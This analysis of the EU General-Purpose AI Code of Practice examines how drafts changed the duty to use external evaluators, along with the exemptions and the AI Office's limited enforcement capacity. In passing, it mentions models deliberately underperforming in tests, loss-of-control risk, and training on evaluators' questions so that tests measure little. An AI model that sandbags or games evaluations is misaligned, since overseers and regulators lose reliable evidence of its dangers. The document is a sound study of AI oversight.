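# External Evaluation, Incident Reporting and Whistleblower Protection under the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

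## The Code of Practice and its reliance on self-assessment

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the Code") is a voluntary set of commitments for companies that develop large AI models and offer them in the European Union. The European Commission published it on 10 July 2025 to help those companies comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last applies only to the most advanced models and relies mostly on the companies that make them to judge their dangers. Three of its provisions involve other people: independent evaluators who test a model, officials who receive reports of serious incidents, and employees who raise concerns. The value of these provisions depends on how much the rest of the chapter leaves to the company's own judgment.

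### Which models, and which duties

A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other businesses can build it into many different products. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The company that develops such a model and places it on the EU market is its provider. The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out some basic duties for every provider: to draw up technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

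Some of these models also carry "systemic risk", which the Act defines as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The definition also requires that the risk have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because of its effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and that it can spread at scale through the products that depend on the model. Because systemic risk can't be measured directly, the lawmakers chose computing power as a proxy. According to the compliance guide *EU AI Act*, a model counts as having systemic risk if it is above a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on a computer).

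Its provider then has four further duties, in the text of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. It must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave);
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at the level of the whole Union;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers;
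- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

The Act assigns all four of these tasks to the provider, so the Code's reliance on self-assessment comes from the Act.

Article 55 does not specify how many tests a company must run or how much risk is too much. Codes of practice under Article 56 fill that gap. A provider may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard (a formal European technical standard) replaces it. A provider that follows neither must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". Under Article 56(6), as amended by the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission assesses whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and publishes the result. In its assessment, it takes utmost account of the opinion of a board of member-state representatives. The Commission and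 the board have already confirmed that this Code is adequate.

### Who wrote it, who signed it, and what a signature does

Thirteen independent experts drew up the Code, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Nine of them are credited on the safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*), which changed considerably over a series of drafts. The AI researcher Matthias Samwald, the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake chaired its working groups.

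Kroet (2025) reported at the start of August 2025 that about 26 companies were among the first to sign. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The page included no explanation for the lower number. The safety chapter is relevant to only a few of the 21 because most general-purpose models fall below the systemic-risk threshold.

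xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show compliance on transparency and copyright some other way. Meta declined to sign, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are not on the list of signatories either. Article 55 of the AI Act still binds any company that has a model with systemic risk on the EU market, whether or not it signs the Code.

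Providers that sign the Code (Signatories) mostly gain an easier relationship with the regulator. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission focuses its enforcement for companies that adhere to the Code on whether they keep to it. Other companies must explain how their own measures satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code point by point, and may face more requests for information and for access to their models. The AI Office also promised to treat new Signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet implemented everything in the Code. Bertuzzi reported that Signatories were also expected to receive smaller fines, and noted that the US administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. A Signatory can withdraw at any time.

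Signing the Code does not prove that a company has complied with the AI Act. Samwald and colleagues wrote in the Code's objectives that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. In 2026, the European Parliament and Council described codes of practice as having "limited legal effect" and granting no presumption of conformity. Harmonised standards do grant that presumption, so a regulator must initially treat a company that follows one as compliant. With the Code, however, the Commission could in principle find that a company had kept every commitment and still failed to meet the requirements of Article 55.

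### The chain of self-assessment

A Signatory works through a sequence of steps before it releases a model, and repeats some of them for as long as the model is on the market. The company makes the decision at every step and has a financial stake in the outcome, because a finding of high risk can mean delay, expensive safeguards or no release. This does not imply that any particular Signatory has distorted a result, but at some points in the process one could do so without breaking a clear rule.

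The company starts by writing its Safety and Security Framework (the "Framework"), which sets out how it assesses and limits systemic risk. In the Framework, the company chooses when to run lighter tests during development, defines the levels of risk it will recognise, describes the safeguards required at each level, and estimates when one of its models will pass the highest level reached so far. It then confirms the Framework under its own internal procedures, at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. The Framework does not need the AI Office's approval. A company can usually estimate roughly how capable its next model will be, so it could set the most demanding level just above what it expects that model to reach.

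Next comes the list of risks. Four are compulsory for every Signatory:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks;
- humans losing control of a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- the manipulation of large populations or of powerful decision-makers.

Beyond these risks, the company draws up its own list from broad categories, with examples such as public mental health, privacy and democratic processes, and decides which entries are systemic. A risk left off the list needs no tests and no threshold, so omitting it saves money. The company also writes the scenarios in which each risk might come about, and the testers' skills must match those of the attackers in the scenario. If the company imagines only amateur attackers, it only has to find out what amateurs could get from the model.

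The company then runs model evaluations, which test what a model can do, tends to do or can be made to do. The requirements in Appendix 3 of the chapter are demanding on paper. Results must be accurate, reproducible and informative about the world outside the laboratory. Testers need expertise, computing power and time, and Samwald and colleagues give at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. Testers must also work hard to bring out the model's full ability, since a dangerous model can score low because of a software bug, a refusal or a badly written prompt, or because it underperforms on purpose. Bias would be hardest to spot here, because a low score favours the company and people tend not to look for mistakes in results they like. Longer testing may also delay sales. At this step the Code requires independent external evaluators alongside the company's own staff,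 with exceptions.

The company uses the results to estimate how likely each harm is and how severe it would be. It may give numbers, which outsiders can at least compare with what happens later, but it may instead use a label such as "moderate", which is very hard to prove wrong.

Measure 4.1 is probably the most important step, because it lets the Signatory set its own criteria for acceptable risk. For the four compulsory risks, the Signatory must define measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must also add a safety margin for errors in the tests and failures in the safeguards. But no official sets the level of acceptable risk, as one might for the maximum dose of a drug or the permitted failure rate of an aircraft part. The margin has to be "appropriate", and the Signatory writes the justification for it. The Signatory can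 also revise its criteria later, as long as it records how and why. Signatories need that freedom because the science of testing these models changes quickly, but one with a profitable model about to exceed a limit could use it to raise the limit. The AI Office would see the change in the revised Framework.

After that the company decides whether to release the model. Under Measure 4.2 it may go ahead only if the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again. A company that ignored its own finding of unacceptable risk would break this commitment. But the company makes that finding itself, and no public body has to license the release. The Framework must describe whether governments or other outsiders have any influence on the decision, and it may say they have none. Commercial pressure is likely to be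 strongest at this point, because the company has already paid for training and competitors are releasing their own models.

Finally, the company sends the AI Office a Model Report, which sets out the model's risks and safeguards, justifies the decision to proceed and describes the conditions under which that justification would fail. The report is due by the day the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the full report can follow up to 15 business days later, with a shorter interim report in the meantime. The company, which profits from the release, writes the report itself, and officials may not see the full version until three weeks after the public has started using the model. The company must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks, which makes selective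 reporting harder. The public gets a summary only so far as publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

The drafters evidently saw the problem with self-assessment. Among the signs of a healthy risk culture, Samwald and colleagues list incentives and independence for risk staff that encourage "an unbiased assessment" of the company's models. They also describe a management structure in which the executive who monitors risk must not run research or product development. Neither is quite an obligation, because the signs are examples and the structure is one way for a company to show that it has divided responsibilities properly. In that structure, executives such as the head of research or the head of product manage the risk that their own work produces. This is sensible because they can change the model, but they also have the most to lose from a delay.

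There is still a decent case for self-assessment. The company has the model, the training data, the computers and many of the people who understand them. Thresholds written by officials could be out of date within months. Samwald and colleagues also acknowledge that the best methods for making these models safe are still unsettled, which is a reason to let companies try different ones. These are good reasons for the company to do the work, but they don't justify letting it be the only one to check that work.

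### What the AI Office can do about it

The Article 55 duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the AI Office could not enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 it can. It has four main powers:

- It can demand documents and information. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline, under the European Commission's *Article 91*.
- It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through a programming interface or to the source code, under the European Commission's *Article 92*.
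- It can request corrective measures and, at the far end, ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- It can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The law firm WSGR points out that refusing access or giving inaccurate information can itself lead to a fine.

Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

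The AI Office must consult the board before it evaluates a model, and it may evaluate one only where the documents it has requested are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, in particular after a formal alert from its scientific panel (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*). The Commission can request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, but this clause omits Article 55, which contains the systemic-risk duties (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 93 Power to Request Measures*). To request measures against a systemic risk, it needs an evaluation that has raised "serious and substantiated concern". So if officials doubt a company's account of its model's dangers, they will probably have to test the model themselves before they can request better safeguards, though they can still impose fines or request that the company restrict the model.

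In the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not sufficient. It had already held such dialogues during the first year and expected, if anything, to intensify them. This is a reasonable way to supervise companies that know more than the AI Office does, but it means that the office's understanding of a model starts from what the company has chosen to test and write down.

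The AI Office's capacity is also limited. The think tank Pour Demain found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The European Parliament and Council have since added a requirement to the Act that the office have adequate resources, but they did not specify an amount. The office can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). With these resources, the office cannot re-examine every Model Report from scratch, so it needs others to tell it where a company's account is wrong.

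Outside evaluators, incident reports and whistleblowers could each do that. Whether they can do it in practice comes down to four questions about each provision:

1. Who decides that the check takes place? If the company can excuse itself on the strength of its own risk assessment, the check may be missing exactly when that assessment is wrong.
2. How independent is the checker? An evaluator hoping for another contract has a reason to go easy on the company, and so does an employee hoping for promotion.
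3. What can the checker see? Someone who meets only the finished product, with its safeguards switched on, will learn less than someone who can test the model without them or read the company's internal records.
4. Who receives the result, and must they act on it? A damaging finding that goes only to the company leaves the decision where it was before.

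## How the drafts changed the duty to use outside evaluators

Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, the Code's thirteen chairs and vice-chairs (the "Chairs"), published three drafts before the final version and rewrote the duty to use outside evaluators each time. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) appeared on 14 November 2024, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on 19 December 2024, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) on 11 March 2025 and the final Code on 10 July 2025.

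The December draft cut the number of cases in which a company needed an outside evaluator. The March draft made outside assessment the default again, and the final text kept that default but reduced what the evaluator has to examine. Critics often describe the eight months of drafting as a steady retreat, which is only partly right for outside evaluation.

| | First draft (Nov 2024) | Second draft (Dec 2024) | Third draft (March 2025) | Final Code (July 2025) |
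|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before release** | Required, if only to a "sufficient" degree | Conditional: only for risks that may exceed those of models already on the market, or that the company can't assess well itself | Required by default for every identified risk | Required by default for each systemic risk |
| **What outsiders examine before release** | The model, through testing; possibly the company's evidence too | Relevant parts of the risk assessment | The risk assessment, including model evaluations | The model, through model evaluations |
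| **Who does it** | For example, the AI Office and third-party evaluators | The AI Office, other government bodies or other qualified assessors | Assessors recognised by the AI Office, or others with the right qualifications | Qualified independent external evaluators |
| **Exceptions before release** | None | No qualified assessor found | Similarly safe or safer model; "safely derived" model; no qualified assessor found; no duty until 2 November 2025 | Similarly safe or safer model; no qualified evaluator found |
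| **After release** | Companies enable testing "as appropriate" | Required, with a safe harbour for testers | Required, through a research programme | Required, except for similarly safe or safer models |

### November 2024: testing for every model

Under the first draft, Signatories would "ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" of every model with systemic risk, without exception. The testing was meant to assess risks and safeguards more accurately and to "provide assurance to external actors". Independent experts could also review the company's evidence, its Framework and its report on the model, but the draft did not require this.

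It is hard to say how demanding this would have been in practice, because the draft set no minimum testing time, did not list the access testers should get and did not define independence. A company could have paid for a week of tests on one risk and called that sufficient. The Chairs knew the rule was unfinished and listed open questions beside it. They asked when outside assessment would be "counterproductive or unnecessary", what makes an evaluator appropriate, and how the Code should allow for the "current immaturity of the industry". The draft was even vaguer about testing after release, which companies would enable "as appropriate", perhaps by giving researchers access and promising not to retaliate against them.

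Even so, the draft went further than the AI Act, as the news site The Decoder pointed out in *EU AI office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft*. Recital 114, part of the Act's non-binding preamble, mentions adversarial testing "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". The Decoder also noted that the Commission could make a code binding across the EU, which the site believed would give outside testing the force of law. It asked whether the AI Office had the expertise to test such models.

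Two other provisions of the first draft probably made companies more nervous. Companies would send the AI Office their report on a model before deciding whether to release it, and would state in their Frameworks when a release would need input or authorisation from outsiders, including the AI Office. Because the AI Office would test the model, read the report in advance and might have a say in the release, it would look a lot like a licensing authority, even though the draft did not create one.

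### December 2024: the conditions arrive

In the second draft, the Chairs explained each change after the provision concerned. Providers had told them that there were too few mature evaluators for a strict mandate, that outside assessment might be unnecessary and onerous, and that the rule could become "a de facto pre-approval regime". Some respondents wanted the commitment to be entirely voluntary, while others wanted it stricter than in the first draft, with mandatory testing before any release.

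The Chairs tried to satisfy both groups by spelling out the cases in which a company needed outsiders. The duty now applied only to a subset of the model's systemic risks. A risk belonged to that subset if either of two things was true:

- the company could not provide sufficient evidence that the model added no risk beyond that of models with systemic risk already on the EU market; or
- the company lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk well itself, for instance because the work required sensitive national-security information.

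Similarity to a model already on the market was sufficient evidence for the first condition. If the company needed an outside evaluator but could not find a qualified one after a good-faith search, it could rely on its own assessment and explain why in its Model Report. Both exceptions that remain in the final Code therefore date from this draft, published five weeks after the first draft.

The similarity test compared a new model with one already on the market, but the external assessment measure did not require the older model to be acceptably safe. If a competitor had released a dangerous model, a company with an equally dangerous one could use its own tests to argue that its model added nothing new.

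The expertise condition was useful because it covered a company whose model resembled an older one but whose staff didn't know enough about a subject such as nuclear weapons to decide what to test for. However, it depended on the company admitting that its staff lacked that knowledge, which companies may be reluctant to do.

To calm fears of a licensing regime, the Chairs pointed out that results from outside evaluations would go into the Model Report, which was now due only when the model went on the market. Providers could also disagree with an assessor's recommendations, as long as they recorded the disagreement. So an outside assessor could not block a release under this draft or any later version.

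The December draft was still a clear improvement for the assessors who were hired. It required them to have relevant expertise, information security and "sufficient levels of independence from the provider", backed by contract terms and conflict-of-interest policies. Companies had to give them adequate access, information, time and resources, let them report their results independently, and guarantee not to retaliate, including by restricting access to the model. Assessors did not have to be based in the EU, and the Chairs wanted to leave room for governments to recognise each other's results.

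The rules for testing after release became firmer too. Companies would promise not to punish researchers who test in good faith and follow agreed rules, an arrangement called a "safe harbour". The suggested performance indicators included access within 30 days of a request and a right to publish after a 60-day notice period. Few respondents had objected to this part of the first draft, which suggests that providers worried less about outside testing in general than about testing that could delay a launch.

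The common criticism applies to the December draft on the most important question, when a company needs an outside evaluator. A company could now skip outside evaluation before release if its model was sufficiently familiar and it had enough expertise of its own.

### March 2025: the default returns

In the third draft, the Chairs reversed the presumption, so that signatories would obtain outside assessments "for all systemic risks identified" unless an exemption applied. The draft's list of commitments summarised the exemption as "unless the model can be deemed sufficiently safe".

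This was stricter than the December draft because, although it still exempted similar models, it made it harder to qualify as similar. The older model had to have either gone through the Code's risk process and met its maker's criteria for acceptable risk, or been on the market before 2 May 2025. It must not have been shown to have material safety or security flaws. The company also needed good visibility into the older model's design, safeguards and risks, which would usually rule out a competitor's closed model.

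The new model then had to meet four criteria of its own:

- no new or different risk scenario that the company could reasonably foresee;
- scores no higher than the older model's on the relevant benchmarks or other state-of-the-art assessments;
- no additional modalities (kinds of input or output, such as images), capabilities or affordances (such as tools it can use);
- no other reason to believe that it posed a greater systemic risk.

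A developer's next flagship model would almost always fail this test, because each flagship is meant to score higher than the last.

The exception for companies that found no assessor also became stricter. The December draft only required them to explain the absence, while the later draft required them to treat it as a source of extra risk and uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks were acceptable. In a borderline case, the lack of an outside assessment could in principle count against release.

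The Chairs also made concessions. They exempted "safely derived" models, those developed from a model already considered safe. They postponed the duty until 2 November 2025 because stakeholders still said that evaluators were too few and too inexperienced. They confirmed that a company could turn down an assessor who would not protect its trade secrets, even if that left it with no qualified assessor. They also removed the condition about missing expertise, so a company with a similar model no longer needed outside help when its own staff lacked the knowledge to assess it.

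The AI Office's role shrank too. Stakeholders had objected to its inclusion among the possible assessors, and the Chairs replied that they had never meant it would necessarily take part before release. Under the March draft, the AI Office could recognise assessors, and companies chose whom to work with. This gave up a valuable source of independence, since the AI Office, unlike a hired evaluator, does not stand to gain further contracts from the company being assessed.

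Some terms improved for evaluators and others got worse. Evaluation teams were to have the access they needed, which could include the model without its safeguards, its written reasoning and, case by case, its internal workings. The Chairs gave at least 20 business days as an example of enough time for most tests. Companies were not to store and analyse the testers' inputs and outputs without permission. However, the measure on testing before release lacked the December draft's guarantees of independent reporting and non-retaliation. The measure on testing after release kept a ban on legal or technical retaliation and a maximum delay of 30 days for publishing most findings. It also added free research credits and access to versions of the model without certain safeguards, but replaced December's "non-restrictive access" with access through an API, the interface that software developers use.

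Two civil-society groups disagreed about whether this draft strengthened the duty to use outside evaluators. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, thought the Code's safeguards as a whole had been "considerably diluted" since the first draft, but welcomed the changes to outside evaluation because they made it harder for providers to "self-exclude". The human-rights organisation WITNESS complained that the draft had weakened outside evaluation by giving companies too much room to exempt themselves "based on internal expertise" or on comparison with similarly safe models.

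WITNESS objected to the internal-expertise test, which was in the December draft but not in the March text. The March text kept the similarity exemption, which WITNESS had good reason to dislike, but made it much tighter than in the December draft. WITNESS also wanted third-party assessment by default for all general-purpose models, including many below the systemic-risk threshold, but none of the drafts went that far.

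The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which took part in the drafting, made a less direct criticism that may have mattered more. It protested that the March text had made it optional to assess risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination and privacy violations. Its summary of its comments concentrates on rights, transparency and copyright and does not mention outside evaluators. But the March draft strengthened outside assessment only for the risks that the company had identified. If a company could leave discrimination off its list, no outsider would have to assess it either.

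CAIDP proposed replacing "signatories are encouraged" with "signatories commit to". This would have changed little in the main rule on outside assessment, because that rule was already an obligation.

### The dispute over what the AI Act allows

Industry's main objection was legal. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade body for technology companies, argued in the Disruptive Competition Project's *How to Finalise the GPAI Code* that legislators had "explicitly rejected" mandatory external assessments when they negotiated the AI Act, and that the Chairs were bringing them back through a voluntary code. It also argued that companies would stop signing if Signatories had to do more than the Act requires, because signing would leave them worse off than companies that don't sign. The law firm Slaughter and May noted that other industry bodies had also singled out the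 "burdensome" external risk assessments.

The legal argument has some force, because Recital 114 mentions internal and external testing as alternatives and nothing in it suggests that every model needs both. But the recital also says "as appropriate", and the two sides disagreed about who decides what is appropriate. Industry thought the provider does. The Chairs thought the Code could identify the cases in which outside testing is appropriate, and said in the second draft that their rule followed from their interpretation of the recital. The wording is consistent with both readings, but the Chairs' reading seems better suited to the purpose of a code, since a code that left every "as appropriate" to the company would give it very little guidance.

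Signing the Code is also voluntary, which answers the legal complaint better than the practical one. The Chairs needed the large developers to sign, because a strict duty that no company accepts produces no evaluations. The threat not to sign therefore gave companies influence over the text, whatever the merits of their legal case.

A more detailed version of industry's position is in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an industry submission filed in the German parliament's lobby register. It makes three factual points: the science and standards of AI evaluation are young, there are few external experts who can assess systemic risks at the level of the model, and nobody has yet established good criteria for telling whether an external test is valid. From these it concludes that a mandate would use up limited resources for no clear benefit. It proposes that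 the Code merely encourage outside assessment, and only when three conditions hold together:

- the model poses additional risks compared with existing models;
- the provider lacks the expertise to assess them;
- the provider can find qualified assessors.

The first two are close to the December conditions, but in December either one was enough to require an outside evaluator, and here both would have to be true. A company with a strong internal team would never have a reason to hire one, however new and dangerous its model was. The most capable models tend to come from companies with strong internal teams, so outside assessment would mostly miss the models for which it matters most.

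The proposal also treats outside assessment as a way to fill gaps in a company's knowledge. Another benefit is independence, which a company can't get by hiring better staff because they would still work for the company.

The factual points deserve more weight. Evaluators were scarce in early 2025, and a mandate could have pushed companies into buying hasty tests from whoever was available. But scarcity mainly justifies a later start date and an exception when no evaluator can be found, and the March draft already had both. It is a weaker reason for making the duty permanently optional, since evaluation firms are more likely to grow if companies have to use them.

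### July 2025: from assessment to evaluation

The final chapter, written by Samwald and colleagues, kept external evaluation as the default, although industry had wanted it to be voluntary. Signatories must have qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations in addition to their own, unless the model is a similarly safe or safer model or the Signatory fails to find a qualified evaluator. The Chairs did narrow the evaluators' task, from "systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations" in the March draft to model evaluations alone.

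The final glossary defines systemic risk assessment as the whole process of identifying risks, analysing them and deciding whether they are acceptable. Model evaluation is one technique within that process. Suppose a company assumes that only amateurs would misuse its model to make a biological weapon, tests the model on that basis and rates the risk as "moderate". An outsider assessing the risk could object to both the assumption and the rating. An outsider hired only to run the tests might see that both are wrong, but the Code does not require the company to ask for that person's opinion on either.

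The Chairs never specified how much of the risk assessment an outside evaluator had to cover under the March draft. On this point, the final Code is close to the first draft, which required outside testing before release and made a review of the company's evidence optional. But the December and March drafts both had the wider scope, and its removal is the largest single loss in the final text.

The similarity exemption became easier to use as well:

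| | Third draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk scenarios** | None that are "new or different" | None that are "materially different" |
| **Benchmark scores** | All lower or equal | Lower or equal within a negligible margin; the company may disregard minor capability gains that don't materially increase the risk |
| **Other differences** | No additional modalities, capabilities or affordances | No known differences likely to increase the risk materially |
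| **Older models that qualify by date** | On the market before 2 May 2025 | On the market before the chapter's publication |

Some of this is sensible, because under the March wording a tiny and harmless improvement on one benchmark could have triggered a full outside assessment. But the duty now depends largely on what counts as "material", and the company is the first to judge that. Small improvements, each immaterial, could also add up to a large one if the company always compares each model with the one just before it.

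The March draft required companies to open a model to outside researchers after release, with no exception for similar models. The final text extended the exemption to this duty too, so the same judgment by the company can now remove the outside check both before and after release.

Other changes made the duty stricter. The separate exemption for safely derived models disappeared, as did the grace period until November 2025. A company that relies on its model's similarity to an older, safe model must justify this in the Model Report and allow a safety margin for uncertainty. If the older model stops counting as safe, the company has six months to find another comparison or complete the work it skipped. The suggested length of a public call for evaluators rose from two weeks to 20 business days. The guidance on testing time also became firmer, since the March draft had treated it only as a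 possible sign that evaluators had enough time.

Protection for evaluators changed little overall. The ban on retaliation still appears in the measure on post-release monitoring but not in the appendix on pre-release evaluation. Pre-release evaluators keep control over the publication of their findings when the company includes their reports in its Model Report. After release, a company may normally delay publication for up to 30 business days, up from 30 days in the March draft.

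The Chairs explained their changes in the second and third drafts but not in the final chapter, so we can only infer why they replaced "assessment" with "evaluation". The most likely reason is that they were moving closer to Recital 114, which is about testing, in response to criticism that they had exceeded the Act. The shortage of evaluators may also have contributed, since it is easier to find a firm that can run a set of biology tests than one that can judge a company's whole case for safety.

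Just before publication, a cross-party group of members of the European Parliament protested in written questions to the Commission about last-minute changes, including "the weakening of risk assessment and mitigation provisions", according to *AI Act code of practice draws 'great concern' from EU lawmakers* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The phrase does not single out outside evaluators, but it is consistent with the changes to the duty to use them. Brando Benifei, who helped lead Parliament's negotiations on the Act, said that "model providers obtained important concessions" and now had no excuse not to uphold the Code, according to Andrews, in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. CCIA Europe still found the text too prescriptive and beyond the Act's scope, but conceded that the safety measures had become more streamlined.

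The lawmakers also objected that most providers had reportedly received the full final draft, while nobody had consulted Parliament on the changes. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, had made a similar complaint in April, arguing in a report that technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" in the drafting (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The US mission to the EU had meanwhile sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code.

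Companies had good access to the drafting process. The Chairs held dedicated workshops for providers from the start but planned extra ones for civil society only after the third draft, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). Still, the March draft tightened the similarity exemption despite companies' objections. That draft was also the last one open to written public comment. The change from assessment to evaluation came later, so most of the people who had asked for stronger outside scrutiny could not comment on it before it was final.

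## Outside evaluation before a model's release

Appendix 3.5 of the Code's safety chapter requires companies to use outside evaluators before releasing a model. How much it requires depends on other provisions. Appendix 3.4 lists what evaluators receive, Appendix 2 defines which models are exempt, and Measures 7.2 to 7.4 cover what the company tells the AI Office about the results.

### The duty and its exceptions

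Under the default Samwald and colleagues kept, the duty applies to each systemic risk the company has identified. The company must still run evaluations itself, and external evaluations must meet the same standards as internal ones.

The duty to use outside evaluators is part of the full risk assessment, which a company must complete before it places a model on the market. It must repeat that assessment if something undermines its case for release and, with some exceptions, every six months for its most capable models. It doesn't have to redo parts that are still valid, so a later assessment may not involve outside evaluators. Lighter tests during development don't require them. A model that the company uses only internally could apparently go without outside evaluation too, because the first full assessment is due only before a model goes on the market.

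A company may do without outside evaluators for a given risk in two cases:

- the model is a "similarly safe or safer model"; or
- the company has failed to appoint qualified evaluators, although it searched early (for example with a public call open for 20 business days) and promptly notified the evaluators it identified.

To be qualified, an evaluator must:

- know a lot about the risk in question and have skill and experience in testing models;
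- have appropriate information security;
- have agreed to protect commercial secrets, if it needs access to them.

No public body accredits evaluators under the Code, so the company judges whether an applicant has enough expertise and adequate security. Evaluators must also be independent, which the Code defines separately.

Appendix 3.5 also bars the company from undermining the tests by storing or analysing the evaluators' inputs and outputs without their express permission. A company that kept the test questions could train its model to give harmless answers to them, and the next evaluation would measure very little. Evaluators will sometimes want to give permission, because the Model Report has to include random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. But the appendix does not stop a company from asking for blanket permission in the contract.

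### What the evaluators receive

Outside evaluators are entitled to the same kinds of resources as the company's own testers. Appendix 3.4 lists four:

- **Access to the model.** Where appropriate, this includes its activations (the numbers it computes internally as it works), gradients (which show how small internal changes would alter its output), logits (the raw scores behind each word it picks) and written reasoning. It also includes the version with the fewest safeguards.
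- **Information**, such as the model's standing instructions, relevant training data, test sets and earlier results.
- **Time** to design, debug, run and analyse the tests, with at least 20 business days as the Code's example.
- **Computing power, staff and engineering support.** The company may take an outside evaluator's word that it has enough staff.

An evaluator who could read or alter an unreleased model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) may first have to pass a background check.

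"Appropriate" is the weak word in this list. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the Code does not specify which access is appropriate when. They distinguish three levels of access. With black-box access, an evaluator can only question the model and read its answers, and sometimes its reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals and lets the evaluator fine-tune it, meaning train it further on the evaluator's own data. White-box access gives the evaluator full access to the model.

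Charnock and colleagues match these levels to the three standards in the Code's definition of "appropriate": best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods. The match matters because the glossary defines best practice as what providers accept as best, so if every large developer offered only black-box access, a company could argue that this was appropriate.

That argument should fail for a flagship model. Appendix 3.2 requires state-of-the-art efforts to bring out a model's abilities and gives fine-tuning as an example. An evaluator with black-box access can't fine-tune the model, so the company would struggle to explain how the outside tests met the standard. Charnock and colleagues also suggest grey-box access for models much more capable than earlier ones.

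Draft EU rules would give the Commission more access to a model it tested itself than the Code guarantees to evaluators hired under it. The Commission would get the model's parameters, the hosting infrastructure and every level of access that the provider's own employees have, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI.

The 20 business days are also only an example, so a company could argue that a simple automated test needs five. Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually catch only obvious problems, because they have no time to build new tests or repeat failed ones. Companies have often allowed much less than 20 days. But a long test can delay the release, and the company may keep changing the model in the meantime, so the evaluators end up testing something quite different from what the public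 gets.

### When a model counts as similarly safe

To use the similarity exception, a company picks an older model as its "safe reference model" and argues that the new one is no riskier. It makes this comparison separately for each risk, so a model might need outside testers for cyberattack risk but not for biological weapons risk.

The older model has to meet three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the chapter's publication on 10 July 2025. Otherwise, it must have gone through the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the AI Office must have received its Model Report.
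2. The company knows enough about its design, abilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the company's own models. It makes the same assumption for another developer's model only if the company has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the parameters.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model must then meet the three conditions of the final similarity test: there is no materially different way for the harm to occur, any gains on quick benchmarks are negligible or immaterial, and no known difference could materially increase the risk.

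The company itself decides whether it meets all six conditions. It must leave a safety margin for uncertainty, but it doesn't need the AI Office's agreement before it goes ahead. Although the AI Office must have received the older model's report, it doesn't have to approve the report or even read it.

Under the date rule, the developers of GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet could use them as references because all four were on the market before July 2025, although none had gone through the Code's process. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, gave these four as examples of models with systemic risk (CSET, 2025). The rule matters less every year for flagship models, which now easily outscore anything from early 2025, but it could still exempt a smaller or cheaper model that performs about as well as an old flagship.

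The Code may rule out a long chain of such comparisons, in which small increases in risk add up. A reference model from after July 2025 must have completed the full assessment, and Appendix 2.2 describes exempt models as not fully assessed. On that reading, an exempt model can't serve as the next reference. The text isn't explicit, but the AI Office could settle the question, since the European Commission says it may issue guidance on the Code's concepts.

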